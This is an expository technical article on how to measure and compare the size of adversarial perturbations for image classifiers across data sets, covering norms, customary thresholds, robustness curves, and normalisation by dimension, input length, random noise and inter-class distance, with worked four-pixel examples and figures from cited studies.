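# Measuring the size of adversarial perturbations across data sets

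## Adversarial perturbations and the trouble with a fixed threshold

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes the classifier err without changing the true class, the one a perfect labeller would give. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported such changes for networks that classify handwritten digits and photographs, and coined the name "adversarial examples" for the altered inputs. The changes were hardly visible.

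Researchers have since judged classifiers largely by the size of the perturbations they withstand. Pixel values are a poor unit for measuring this size, because the same value can be a harmless change on one data set and a drastic one on another.

### An example with four pixels

Take a grey image of two rows and two columns. The top row has the values 0.6 and 0.3, the bottom row 0.5 and 0.2. The task is to name the brighter column, and the true class is "left", since the left column adds up to 1.1 and the right to 0.5. Suppose that training has produced a classifier that computes the score

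5 × (top left) − 1 × (top right) + 3 × (bottom left) − 1 × (bottom right) − 3.4

and answers "left" when the score is positive. Here the score is 0.6, so the answer is correct. The decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction switches, consists of all images with a score of zero.

Darkening both left pixels by 0.07 and brightening both right pixels by 0.07 lowers the score to −0.1. This change is an adversarial perturbation, because the classifier now answers "right" although the left column is still brighter, at 0.96 against 0.64. A norm expresses the size of a perturbation as a single number, and three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.28. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, here 0.14. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, here 0.07.

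### The smallest change and the worst change

One standard optimisation problem asks for the smallest change δ that alters the prediction f(x):

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here n is the number of pixel values, and the last condition ensures that the result is a valid image. The solution is the minimal perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in the ℓ2 norm and also required the new prediction to be a label they chose.

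The other problem fixes a threshold ε in advance and asks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the true class, and the loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from y. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built adversarial training around this problem. The method adjusts the network parameters to make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity between images, so they limited the changes in the ℓ∞ norm and left more comprehensive notions of similarity to future research.

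If a classifier labels an input correctly, some perturbation of size at most ε causes an error exactly when the input's minimal perturbation is no larger than ε. The minimal perturbations of all inputs therefore determine the outcome at every threshold, while solving the problem for a fixed ε gives the outcome only at that threshold.

### An exact answer for linear classifiers

A linear classifier predicts from the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant. To reach the decision boundary, δ has to shift the score by |w·x + b|. Hölder's inequality limits the shift that a change of a given length can produce: |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ ‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. It follows, as Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove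 in an appendix, that

size of the minimal perturbation = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*

In the four-pixel example the score is 0.6 and the weights are (5, −1, 3, −1).

| Norm of δ | Dual norm of w | Minimal size | Change that attains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 5 (largest weight) | 0.12 | (−0.12, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | 6 (Euclidean length) | 0.10 | (−0.083, +0.017, −0.050, +0.017) |
| ℓ∞ | 10 (sum of absolute weights) | 0.06 | (−0.06, +0.06, −0.06, +0.06) |

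Each of these changes brings the score to exactly zero, and making the change even slightly larger flips the prediction. The formula ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values, but this does not matter here because all the altered pixels stay within them.

The ℓ∞ case helps explain why images are such easy targets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed that if a linear model's weights have an average magnitude m, changing every pixel of an n-pixel image by ε can shift the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested a linear model that tells 3s from 7s in MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

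### Attacks on neural networks give upper bounds

No such formula exists for neural networks, so researchers search for perturbations with algorithms called attacks. Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of perturbation length and loss, and looked for the weighting at which the prediction just changed. This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it generally is not. Later attacks mostly follow the gradient of the loss over many small steps. A successful attack returns a perturbation that changes the prediction, but a shorter one may exist, so the length found is an upper bound on the minimum, as Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) state in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Likewise, an attack that finds nothing within ε does not prove that the classifier is robust at ε.

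*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers of ballot images, reports a network with a robust accuracy of 0 at ε = 64/255 but 0.453 at ε = 255/255. The larger threshold allows every change that the smaller one allows, so the true robust accuracy at 255/255 must also be 0. At that threshold, the attack must have failed on inputs for which a successful perturbation exists.

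It is harder to say how much ordinary evaluations overestimate robustness. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found nearly the same final loss every time, which suggested to them that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. They conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Scionis and colleagues have since compared their own combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, the fixed sequence of four attacks used by the public ranking RobustBench. In the ℓ2 norm, their combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known perturbations on 12 of 13 defences, and it used 4,000 passes through the model while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Published robustness figures are therefore best read as optimistic estimates.

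### How thresholds became customary

Goodfellow and colleagues gave reasons for some of the early thresholds. They argued that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. For photographs from the ImageNet collection they used ε = 0.007, the smallest 8-bit step after the network converts the pixel values. They justified 0.25 for MNIST by arguing that its pixels are close to either pure ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits when pixel values vary within a range of width 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they used 0.1, but on preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the three thresholds are not in the same unit.

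By 2020 other thresholds had become standard, typically 0.1 or 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 for CIFAR-10, all in the ℓ∞ norm. Risse and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, "no reasons for these choices are given". They also reviewed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences of 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a handful and five for a wide range. Three of the last five analysed randomised smoothing, which yields a radius for each input anyway.

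*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) repeats this complaint, saying that, to its authors' knowledge, the perturbation sizes used in its field are arbitrary for each data set. It proposes fixing a target attack success rate, defined as 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (ordinary accuracy), and choosing the ε that produces it. This makes the choice reproducible, but it also ties the threshold to whichever classifier supplies the accuracies, so a more robust classifier would yield a larger ε on the same data.

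Recent work still sets the threshold by eye. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) used six data sets in *SORA*, a paper on adversarial training that takes less computation. They set ε to 8/255 on five of them, "similar to all previous works", but lowered it to 3/255 on TissueMNIST, which consists of 28 × 28 grey images of kidney cells. They wanted to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid distorting an image so much that its true label changed. Both concerns are sensible, but the explanation includes no calculation that would favour 3/255 over 2/255 or 4/255. They also kept ε at 8/255 for PathMNIST, a set of small colour images of tissue, although they describe both medical sets as having shorter distances between classes than CIFAR-10.

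Other researchers have used different thresholds on comparable material. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and reaches the same conclusions at 8/255. In the ballot study, changes up to 8/255 were imperceptible and became noticeable from 16/255. Each of these judgements may be right for its own images, but they don't show whether 3/255 on kidney cells is a milder test than 8/255 on photographs.

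Not everyone accepts imperceptibility as the criterion. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) point out that usually no person supervises the classifier, so an attacker often has little reason to keep a change small. In their view, small perturbations matter for engineering robustness, such as robustness to sensor wear. On that view, the right threshold depends on how much the inputs vary in use, which can't be determined from whether a change is visible.

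### Robustness curves and their crossings

Instead of defending one threshold, an evaluation can report all of them. The robust error at ε is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation within ε. Plotted against every ε, it forms the robustness curve, which Risse and colleagues define as

R(ε) = P(there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y)

where P is the probability over inputs x with true class y, and d is the distance in the chosen norm. At ε = 0 the curve starts at the ordinary error rate, and from there it can only rise or stay level. Because attacks overestimate the minimal perturbation, a measured curve lies on or below the true one. The idea has a forerunner in a quantity that Bastani and colleagues named adversarial frequency and that Serban and colleagues describe: the probability that an input's minimal perturbation is at most ε.

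Risse and colleagues illustrate the need for the whole curve with two classifiers that both separate a toy data set perfectly. The first has a robust error of 0.5 at some threshold ε and also at 2ε. The second has a robust error of 0 at ε and 1 at 2ε, so which classifier appears more robust depends on the threshold chosen.

The same happened with real networks. Risse and colleagues measured the robust error of five small convolutional networks that other researchers had published in 2019 and 2020, using the CIFAR-10 test set and the ℓ∞ norm. The figures are of historical interest as a record of defences, since the field now uses much larger models.

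| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss (KW) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training (MMR + AT) | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Margin regularisation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together (MMR-UNIV) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Adversarial training ranks first at a threshold of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Its fall from third to fourth, behind MMR-UNIV, deserves little weight because the two estimates differ by only 0.01. The reversal against KW deserves more weight because adversarial training leads by 0.05 at the smallest threshold and trails by 0.19 at the largest. All three thresholds lie within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 typically used.

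The robust error curves of two classifiers can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two disjoint finite sets of thresholds, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first classifier has lower robust error at every threshold in one set and the second has lower robust error at every threshold in the other. Their construction needs only points on a line. One classifier has its boundary at −d and the other at +d, with all class-0 points to the left of −d and all class-1 points to the right of +d. For thresholds up to d, only class-0 points can lie within the threshold distance of the first boundary, and only class-1 points within that distance of the second. Each classifier's robust error therefore rises in steps as the threshold grows, and the points can be spaced to make the curves cross wherever needed.

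A fixed threshold can also distort training. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the curves of networks trained for ε = 0.1 bend at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that the bend may be a sign of overfitting, with training having pushed the decision boundary only just past the threshold.

Which of two classifiers looks more robust can also depend on the norm. For a single linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the curve along the ε axis. In the four-pixel example, the factor from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 is 10/6, so 0.06 becomes 0.10. But the factor depends on the weights, so two linear classifiers can have curves that cross in one norm and not in the other. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with margin regularisation against ℓ2 perturbations beat MMR-UNIV at 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and lost to it at 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm. Both thresholds are conventional.

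Current defences show the same instability. Scionis and colleagues found that moving ε away from the RobustBench reference value changes the rank of nearly every defence. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 norm, and on ImageNet all ten models moved by at least two in the ℓ∞ norm. They propose an index that sums up how far a defence falls short of the best defence at each value of ε. The index gives one ranking for a given data set and norm, but it does not provide a way to compare a perturbation size on CIFAR-10 with one on ImageNet.

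### What a comparable measure has to remove

Three things hinder such a comparison. The first is the unit of the pixel values. If the pixels of the four-pixel image run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, its minimal perturbation in the ℓ∞ norm goes from 0.06 to 15.3, although the picture is the same.

The Euclidean (ℓ2) length of a perturbation also depends on the image's dimension, the number of pixel values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and 12.17 on a 224 × 224 colour image from ImageNet-100, which has 150,528. Both lengths are calculated from the image sizes that Teymourian and colleagues list. An ℓ2 threshold carried over unchanged from the small images to the large ones therefore limits the change per pixel much more strictly.

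Even when two data sets share the same units and dimension, their classes can be spaced differently. Risse and colleagues consider robustness at 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm reasonable to demand on MNIST but impossible on a set of German traffic signs, where images of different classes can lie far closer together. In the four-pixel example, the spacing is easy to calculate. The two columns become equally bright once every pixel has moved by 0.15 in the least favourable direction, so the minimal perturbation of 0.06 is two fifths of the distance to a real change of class. For photographs, nobody can write down the rule that determines the true class, so the spacing has to be estimated from the data.

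## Correcting for the number of pixels, the units and the norm of the input

Differences in units and dimension are easier to correct for than other obstacles to comparison, because the corrections don't require knowledge of the classes. Researchers put pixel values on a common scale, average the change over all values, or divide the norm of the perturbation by the norm of the input. Some also compare adversarial perturbations with random noise.

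### A common scale and an average change

If a feature can take values from a to b, dividing a change by b − a gives its size as a share of that range. In the four-pixel example, this converts 15.3 grey levels back to 0.06. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports ℓ∞ distances this way, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.031 stands for 8/256.

Many networks expect inputs on a different scale, with each colour channel's mean subtracted and the result divided by the channel's standard deviation. A threshold set after that step would correspond to a different change in pixel values for each data set, and even for each channel. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, avoid this by treating the normalisation as part of the classifier, so their thresholds refer to the original pixel scale.

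The usual correction for dimension is the root-mean-square change:

RMS(δ) = √((δ₁² + … + δₙ²) / n) = ‖δ‖₂ / √n

Szegedy and colleagues reported distortion as a root-mean-square size in 2013. A uniform change of 8/255 has a root-mean-square size of 0.031 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 images, although its ℓ2 norm is seven times as large on an ImageNet-100 image.

If we replace each pixel of the four-pixel image with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels, the picture looks the same but has 16 values. Suppose the classifier averages each block before it computes the score. Each original weight then becomes four weights, each a quarter as large, and the Euclidean length of the weights falls from 6 to 3. The minimal perturbation in the ℓ2 norm rises from 0.10 to 0.6/3 = 0.20, while its root-mean-square size stays at 0.05.

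Published distortions are in different units. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the mean of the squared changes without taking the square root, so a uniform change of 8/255 gives 0.00098, and doubling a perturbation quadruples its distortion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* divides by the "total number of pixels". If that number counts each colour pixel once instead of once per channel, the distortion is √3 (about 1.7) times as large.

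The average also has no natural limit. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) observe that Szegedy and colleagues derived no formal cut-off, and infer from the published results that a root-mean-square change of up to about 0.1 counted as too small to alter the true class.

### Converting a threshold from one norm to another

The factor √n also links the norms. For any change δ of n values,

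‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞

and the right-hand side is an equality when every value changes by the same amount. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use this relation to set their ℓ2 threshold at √n times their ℓ∞ threshold, "to ensure fair comparison". For a linear classifier with no zero weights, the most damaging changes under the two thresholds then have the same Euclidean length.

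However, the two thresholds can allow different shifts in the score. By Hölder's inequality, an ℓ∞ change of size ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, and an ℓ2 change of size ε√n can shift it by up to ε√n‖w‖₂, which is never smaller. In the four-pixel example, an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.055 allows a shift of 0.55, too little to overturn the score of 0.6. The converted ℓ2 threshold of 0.11 allows a shift of 0.66, enough to flip the answer.

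Fawzi and colleagues object to judging norms by this conversion. The changes allowed under an ℓ∞ threshold form a cube, and the converted ℓ2 threshold gives the smallest ball with the same centre that contains it. As the dimension grows, the fraction of the ball's volume that the cube fills approaches zero, so the ball may well contain images of another class even if the cube does not.

They suggest choosing the ball with the same volume as the cube, which for large n means multiplying √n by √(2/(πe)), or about 0.48. They leave out the derivation, but the factor follows from the two volumes. The cube has volume (2ε)ⁿ, and for large n a ball of radius r has volume roughly (2πe/n)^(n/2) rⁿ. Setting these equal gives r = ε√n · √(2/(πe)). For ε = 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the ℓ2 threshold is then 0.84 instead of 1.74.

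The difference matters in an example from a lecture by Goodfellow, which Fawzi and colleagues discuss. An ℓ2 threshold of 3.96 was large enough to include both a natural 3 and a natural 7. Dividing it by √784 gave an ℓ∞ threshold of 0.14, which ruled out the earlier attempts to change the class. Matching the volumes would have given an ℓ∞ threshold of about 0.3. Fawzi and colleagues still thought the ℓ∞ norm was probably the better choice for digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. But they also constructed a set of pictures of sports balls in which every pixel differs by less than 0.11 between any two images, and there the ℓ2 norm separated the classes better. They concluded that the right norm depends on the application. Two thresholds with equal volume admit equally large sets of images, but a classifier may get more images wrong in one set than in the other.

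### The size allowed and the size used

Converting thresholds is of limited use if attacks don't use the full threshold. Shirian and colleagues faced this problem when they compared ordinary ℓ1 attacks with versions that also cap the change to any single value. A capped attack might look more evenly spread only because it changes the image less. They therefore recorded the ℓ1 size of each successful capped perturbation and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its threshold. The paired sizes differed by a median of less than one part in a million.

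The pairs still differed greatly in other respects. The medians below are for APGD, an attack that follows the gradient and adapts its step size.

| Data set and network | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective number of changed values, uncapped | Effective number of changed values, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |

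The effective number of changed values is ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², so of two perturbations with equal ℓ1 size, the one with the higher effective number has the smaller ℓ2 size. Based on these medians, the uncapped perturbations were about 1.6 times as large as the capped ones in the ℓ2 norm on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 times as large on ImageNet. Their largest changes were about 5 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 29 times as large on ImageNet. No fixed factor could convert the ℓ1 sizes into ℓ2 or ℓ∞ sizes, so evaluators have to measure the perturbations in each norm directly.

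The limits on pixel values also keep perturbations below the threshold. A black pixel can only become brighter, so it stays unchanged if the most damaging change would darken it. In an image with a black background, this can affect most of the pixels.

### Dividing by the length of the input

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, defined the robustness of a classifier as a relative size, with the input's own length as the baseline:

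ρ = average over inputs x of ‖δ(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Here δ(x) is the minimal perturbation of x. Dividing its norm by the norm of x corrects for both units and dimension, because the ratio stays the same if all pixel values grow by the same factor, and the factor √n cancels.

To estimate δ(x), their attack approximates the classifier near the current image with a linear one, moves the image to the nearest boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats until the prediction changes. They compared it with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of ±ε in every pixel, with ε set to the smallest value that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. The networks are out of date, but the figures still show how the ratio behaves.

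| Data set | Network | Ratio found by DeepFool | Ratio found by the fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.030 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 |

The second attack gives ratios 3.5 to 25 times as large and reverses the order of the two ImageNet networks. Fawzi and colleagues later used the DeepFool attack and found a ratio of 0.003 for VGG-16 and VGG-19, two deeper ImageNet networks of the same period.

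On DeepFool's figures, the MNIST networks withstand relative perturbations 40 to 100 times as large as the ImageNet networks do. We can't attribute this gap to the networks or the difficulty of the tasks without first working out how much of it comes from the difference in input dimension alone.

### Random noise as a baseline

In high dimensions, a change in a random direction has to be much longer than an adversarial one to alter a prediction. Fawzi and colleagues define the robustness of an input to uniform noise as

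largest r such that P(f(x + u) ≠ f(x)) ≤ α

where u is a random change of length r, with every direction equally likely, and α is a small tolerated probability of a changed prediction. They average this length over all inputs. For linear classifiers and α below 1/12, they prove that the average lies between C₁√n and C₂√n times the average minimal perturbation, with

C₁ = 1/√(2 ln(2/α)) and C₂ = 1/√(1 − 12α)

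For α = 0.01, the two constants are 0.31 and 1.07. They differ because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the weights, so very little of the noise moves the input towards the decision boundary.

They also measured the gap with support vector machines, classifiers trained to leave a wide margin around the boundary. The first task was to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST, with 2,000 training images scaled to Euclidean length 1. They used α = 0.01 and tried 500 random changes at each length. The linear classifier's average minimal perturbation was 0.08 and its robustness to noise was 0.97, so the noise could be almost as long as the image. For aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, the figures were 0.04 and 0.94.

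Robustness to random noise is about 12 times the minimal perturbation for the digits and 23.5 times for the photographs. A normal approximation, which the paper does not use, gives almost the same ratios. The component of random noise of length r along the weights has a standard deviation of about r/√n, and a normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations with probability 0.01. Robustness to noise should therefore be √n/2.33 times the minimal perturbation, which is 12.0 times for the digits, with 784 values, and 23.8 times for the photographs, with 3,072.

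This close fit counts against using random noise as a baseline. If the ratio for a linear classifier depends only on n and α, a boundary very close to the data gets the same ratio as one with a wide margin. Dividing by the noise figure would then remove the differences in robustness that the measure is meant to detect.

The noise figure may be infinite when the boundaries are curved. Fawzi and colleagues did not compute it for support vector machines with a radial basis function kernel, which can assign a few small regions of the input space to one class and the rest to the other. Inputs of the second class can then withstand noise of any length.

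Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, ran the comparison on neural networks. They split CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a set of German traffic signs into two-class tasks and trained a small convolutional network on each. They then used a gradient-based attack to look for a short adversarial perturbation of each image. When the attack found one, they drew 2,000 random changes from a ball whose radius was a multiple of that perturbation's length. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one of the 2,000 changes caused an error. The figures are medians over tasks, for test images.

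| Radius of the ball | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the adversarial length | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% | 5.1% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% | 36.07% |

For two networks trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a radius of 10 times the adversarial length gave 2.5% and 1.4%. The low figures for these much larger images are consistent with a theorem in the same paper that the chance of random noise crossing a nearby flat boundary falls exponentially with dimension.

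The fit is only qualitative, however. With a flat boundary and 3,072 values, the normal approximation gives a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that at least one of 2,000 random changes at 10 times the adversarial length causes an error. The measured share on CIFAR-10 was 41%. The boundaries may curve towards the images, or the attack may have overestimated the minimal perturbations. Either way, the √n rule for linear classifiers does not convert noise figures into adversarial ones for these networks.

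### What to expect as images get larger

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) bounds the minimal perturbation for convolutional networks with random weights and two possible answers. For any fixed input of n values between −1 and 1, with probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step flips the answer, and the step's length is at most a constant that does not grow with n. If most of the input values are well away from 0, the input's length grows in proportion to √n, so the ratio of the minimal perturbation's length to the input's length is at most a constant times 1/√n.

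The proof is easiest to follow if its single step is replaced with many tiny ones. With high probability, the network's output at x is no larger than a constant a, its gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign. A much shorter perturbation is impossible in general, because flipping the sign of a random linear classifier takes a change of order ‖x‖/√n with high probability.

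The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, and the number of channels must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function that each layer applies to its outputs must be smooth, which excludes the widely used ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover it. The most important condition is that the weights are random. An untrained network has no task and no true classes, so the theorem describes changes of prediction and does not cover trained classifiers.

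Even so, the factor 1/√n accounts for much of the pattern in DeepFool's figures. Multiplying the ratios by √n, assuming ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels, gives 3.1 and 5.6 for the MNIST networks, 1.3 and 1.7 for those on CIFAR-10, and 0.7 and 1.0 for those on ImageNet. This reduces the spread from a hundredfold to less than eightfold. The match with the theorem is suggestive at best, because six old networks are a small sample and the theorem does not specify the constant.

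The ℓ1 experiments support the same conclusion. Shirian and colleagues set their main threshold at 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. With 224 × 224 ImageNet images, the threshold per input value is only about a tenth of that for CIFAR-10. The uncapped APGD attack nevertheless succeeded on 89% of the images that the ResNet-50 had classified correctly, compared with 96% for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

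The root-mean-square change and the ratio of the perturbation's norm to the input's norm describe how much an image has changed, whatever its resolution. But the same figure on a large image and a small one is probably not an equal test, because an attack can change more values in the large image.

### When every image becomes brighter

The ratio to the input's length also changes when we add the same constant to every pixel, although such a shift is irrelevant to the task. If we add 0.3 to every pixel of every image in the four-pixel data set, and lower the constant in the classifier's score from −3.4 to −5.2 to compensate, the distances between images do not change. The example image now has the values 0.9 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.8 and 0.5 in the bottom row. Its score is still 0.6, its minimal ℓ2 perturbation is still 0.10, and the columns still become equally bright after a change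 of length 0.30. But the length of the image rises from 0.86 to 1.44, so the relative size of the perturbation falls by 40%, from 0.116 to 0.070, even though the classifier is as robust as before.

Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. The original image has a mean of 0.4, and subtracting this from every pixel leaves an image of length 0.32 and gives the perturbation a relative size of 0.32. For the same classifier and perturbation, a ratio computed on preprocessed inputs can therefore be several times larger or smaller than one computed on raw pixels.

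Subtracting the image's mean before dividing by its norm would help, because the norm then measures contrast and the ratio stays at 0.32 however bright the data set becomes. But contrast can also come from parts of the image that don't matter to the task. A black-and-white pattern in an extra column, for example, would increase the contrast and lower the ratio without bringing the classes any closer together.

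Scaling all images to the same length does not make the classes in different data sets equally far apart. Fawzi and colleagues scaled every image in both of their tasks to length 1, yet the average distance to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs. A correction that ignores the labels cannot account for such differences. For example, relabelling the CIFAR-10 photographs as "animal" or "vehicle" would put cats and dogs in the same class, and the nearest image of another class would usually be farther away. The pixel range, the number of values and the length of every image would not change.

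## Distance to the nearest input of another class

The distance from an input to the nearest input of another class depends on the labels, so it can reflect how close together the classes of a data set lie. Adding the same constant to every pixel of every image does not change this distance. Dividing a perturbation's length by it corrects for units and dimension, as dividing by the input's own length does.

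Fawzi and colleagues used the average of these distances as a baseline. For m training inputs x₁, …, xₘ with classes y₁, …, yₘ, they define

κ = (D₁ + … + Dₘ) / m, where Dᵢ = minimum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖₂ over all j with yⱼ ≠ yᵢ

The inter-class distance Dᵢ is the distance from the input xᵢ to the nearest training input with a different label. Finding the minimal perturbation is a similar minimisation problem, but it searches all possible images for the nearest one that changes the classifier's prediction. Because the training set is finite, comparing every pair of inputs gives the exact inter-class distances.

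The four-pixel "left" image from earlier has 0.6 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.5 and 0.2 in the bottom row. In this example, the data set contains two images of the class "right".

| "Right" image | Top row | Bottom row | ℓ2 distance from the "left" image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.81 |

The "left" image has an inter-class distance of 0.51 and a minimal ℓ2 perturbation of 0.10, so the perturbation's relative size is 0.10/0.51 ≈ 0.20. Brightening every image by 0.3 leaves this ratio unchanged but lowers the ratio of the perturbation to the input's own length by 40%.

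The inter-class distance still overstates the change needed to alter the true class. The two columns become equally bright after a change of length 0.30, but the data set contains no "right" image that close. If we add a third "right" image, with 0.4 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.4 in the bottom row, the inter-class distance drops to 0.36 and the relative size rises to 0.28, although the classifier and the perturbation are the same. When the labels are correct, Dᵢ is an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the true class, and adding data can only lower it.

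### Support vector machines on digits and photographs

Fawzi and colleagues call a classifier "not robust" when its mean minimal perturbation is far below κ. They applied this criterion to support vector machines on the tasks described above, 4s against 5s from MNIST (κ = 0.72) and aeroplanes against cars from CIFAR-10 (κ = 0.39). Besides the linear classifier, they trained machines with polynomial boundaries of degree 2 and 3 and with radial basis functions (RBF) of two widths, where a smaller width allows a more flexible boundary. The percentages in the table are calculated from their rounded figures.

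| Classifier | Digits: mean minimal perturbation | Share of κ | Photographs: mean minimal perturbation | Share of κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.08 | 11% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 0.19 | 26% | 0.03 | 8% |
| Polynomial, degree 3 | 0.24 | 33% | 0.04 | 10% |
| RBF, width parameter 1 | 0.16 | 22% | 0.04 | 10% |
| RBF, width parameter 0.1 | 0.32 | 44% | 0.06 | 15% |

The linear classifier for digits withstands perturbations twice as large as the one for photographs, but the two are about equally robust relative to κ. Even relative to κ, the more flexible classifiers are two to three times as robust on the digits as on the photographs, so the spacing of the classes explains only part of the difference in their robustness.

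Fawzi and colleagues judged the linear digit classifier highly non-robust, the most flexible digit classifier highly robust, and all five photograph classifiers non-robust. They set no numerical cut-off for "far below", so it is unclear how their criterion applies to values between 22% and 33%. The true shares may also be lower, since the measured perturbations are only upper bounds.

A low share of κ can reflect the type of classifier more than its training. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors, its mean minimal perturbation is at most half the distance between the classes' average images. That limit is 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photographs, or 19% and 15% of κ. Their linear classifiers made errors, which loosens the limit, but an accurate linear classifier's mean minimal perturbation must be far below κ on both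 tasks.

### What share of the distance a classifier can keep

Fawzi and colleagues do not calculate what share of κ the best possible classifier would reach, but two reference points follow from the definition.

κ is an upper bound on the mean minimal perturbation over the training inputs if the classifier labels all of them correctly. Such a classifier gives xᵢ and its nearest neighbour of another class different labels, so moving xᵢ to that neighbour changes the prediction. The minimal perturbation of xᵢ is therefore at most Dᵢ, and averaging over the training inputs gives the bound. The bound can fail if the classifier makes training errors. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same label has no decision boundary, so no perturbation changes its prediction.

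The lower mark comes from the one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training input. If xᵢ moves by less than Dᵢ/2, it is still more than Dᵢ/2 from every training input of another class, by the triangle inequality. The closest training input is then the original xᵢ or another input of the same class, so the label stays the same. The minimal perturbation of each training input is therefore at least Dᵢ/2, and the mean is at least κ/2, provided that the classifier measures distance in the same norm as Dᵢ.

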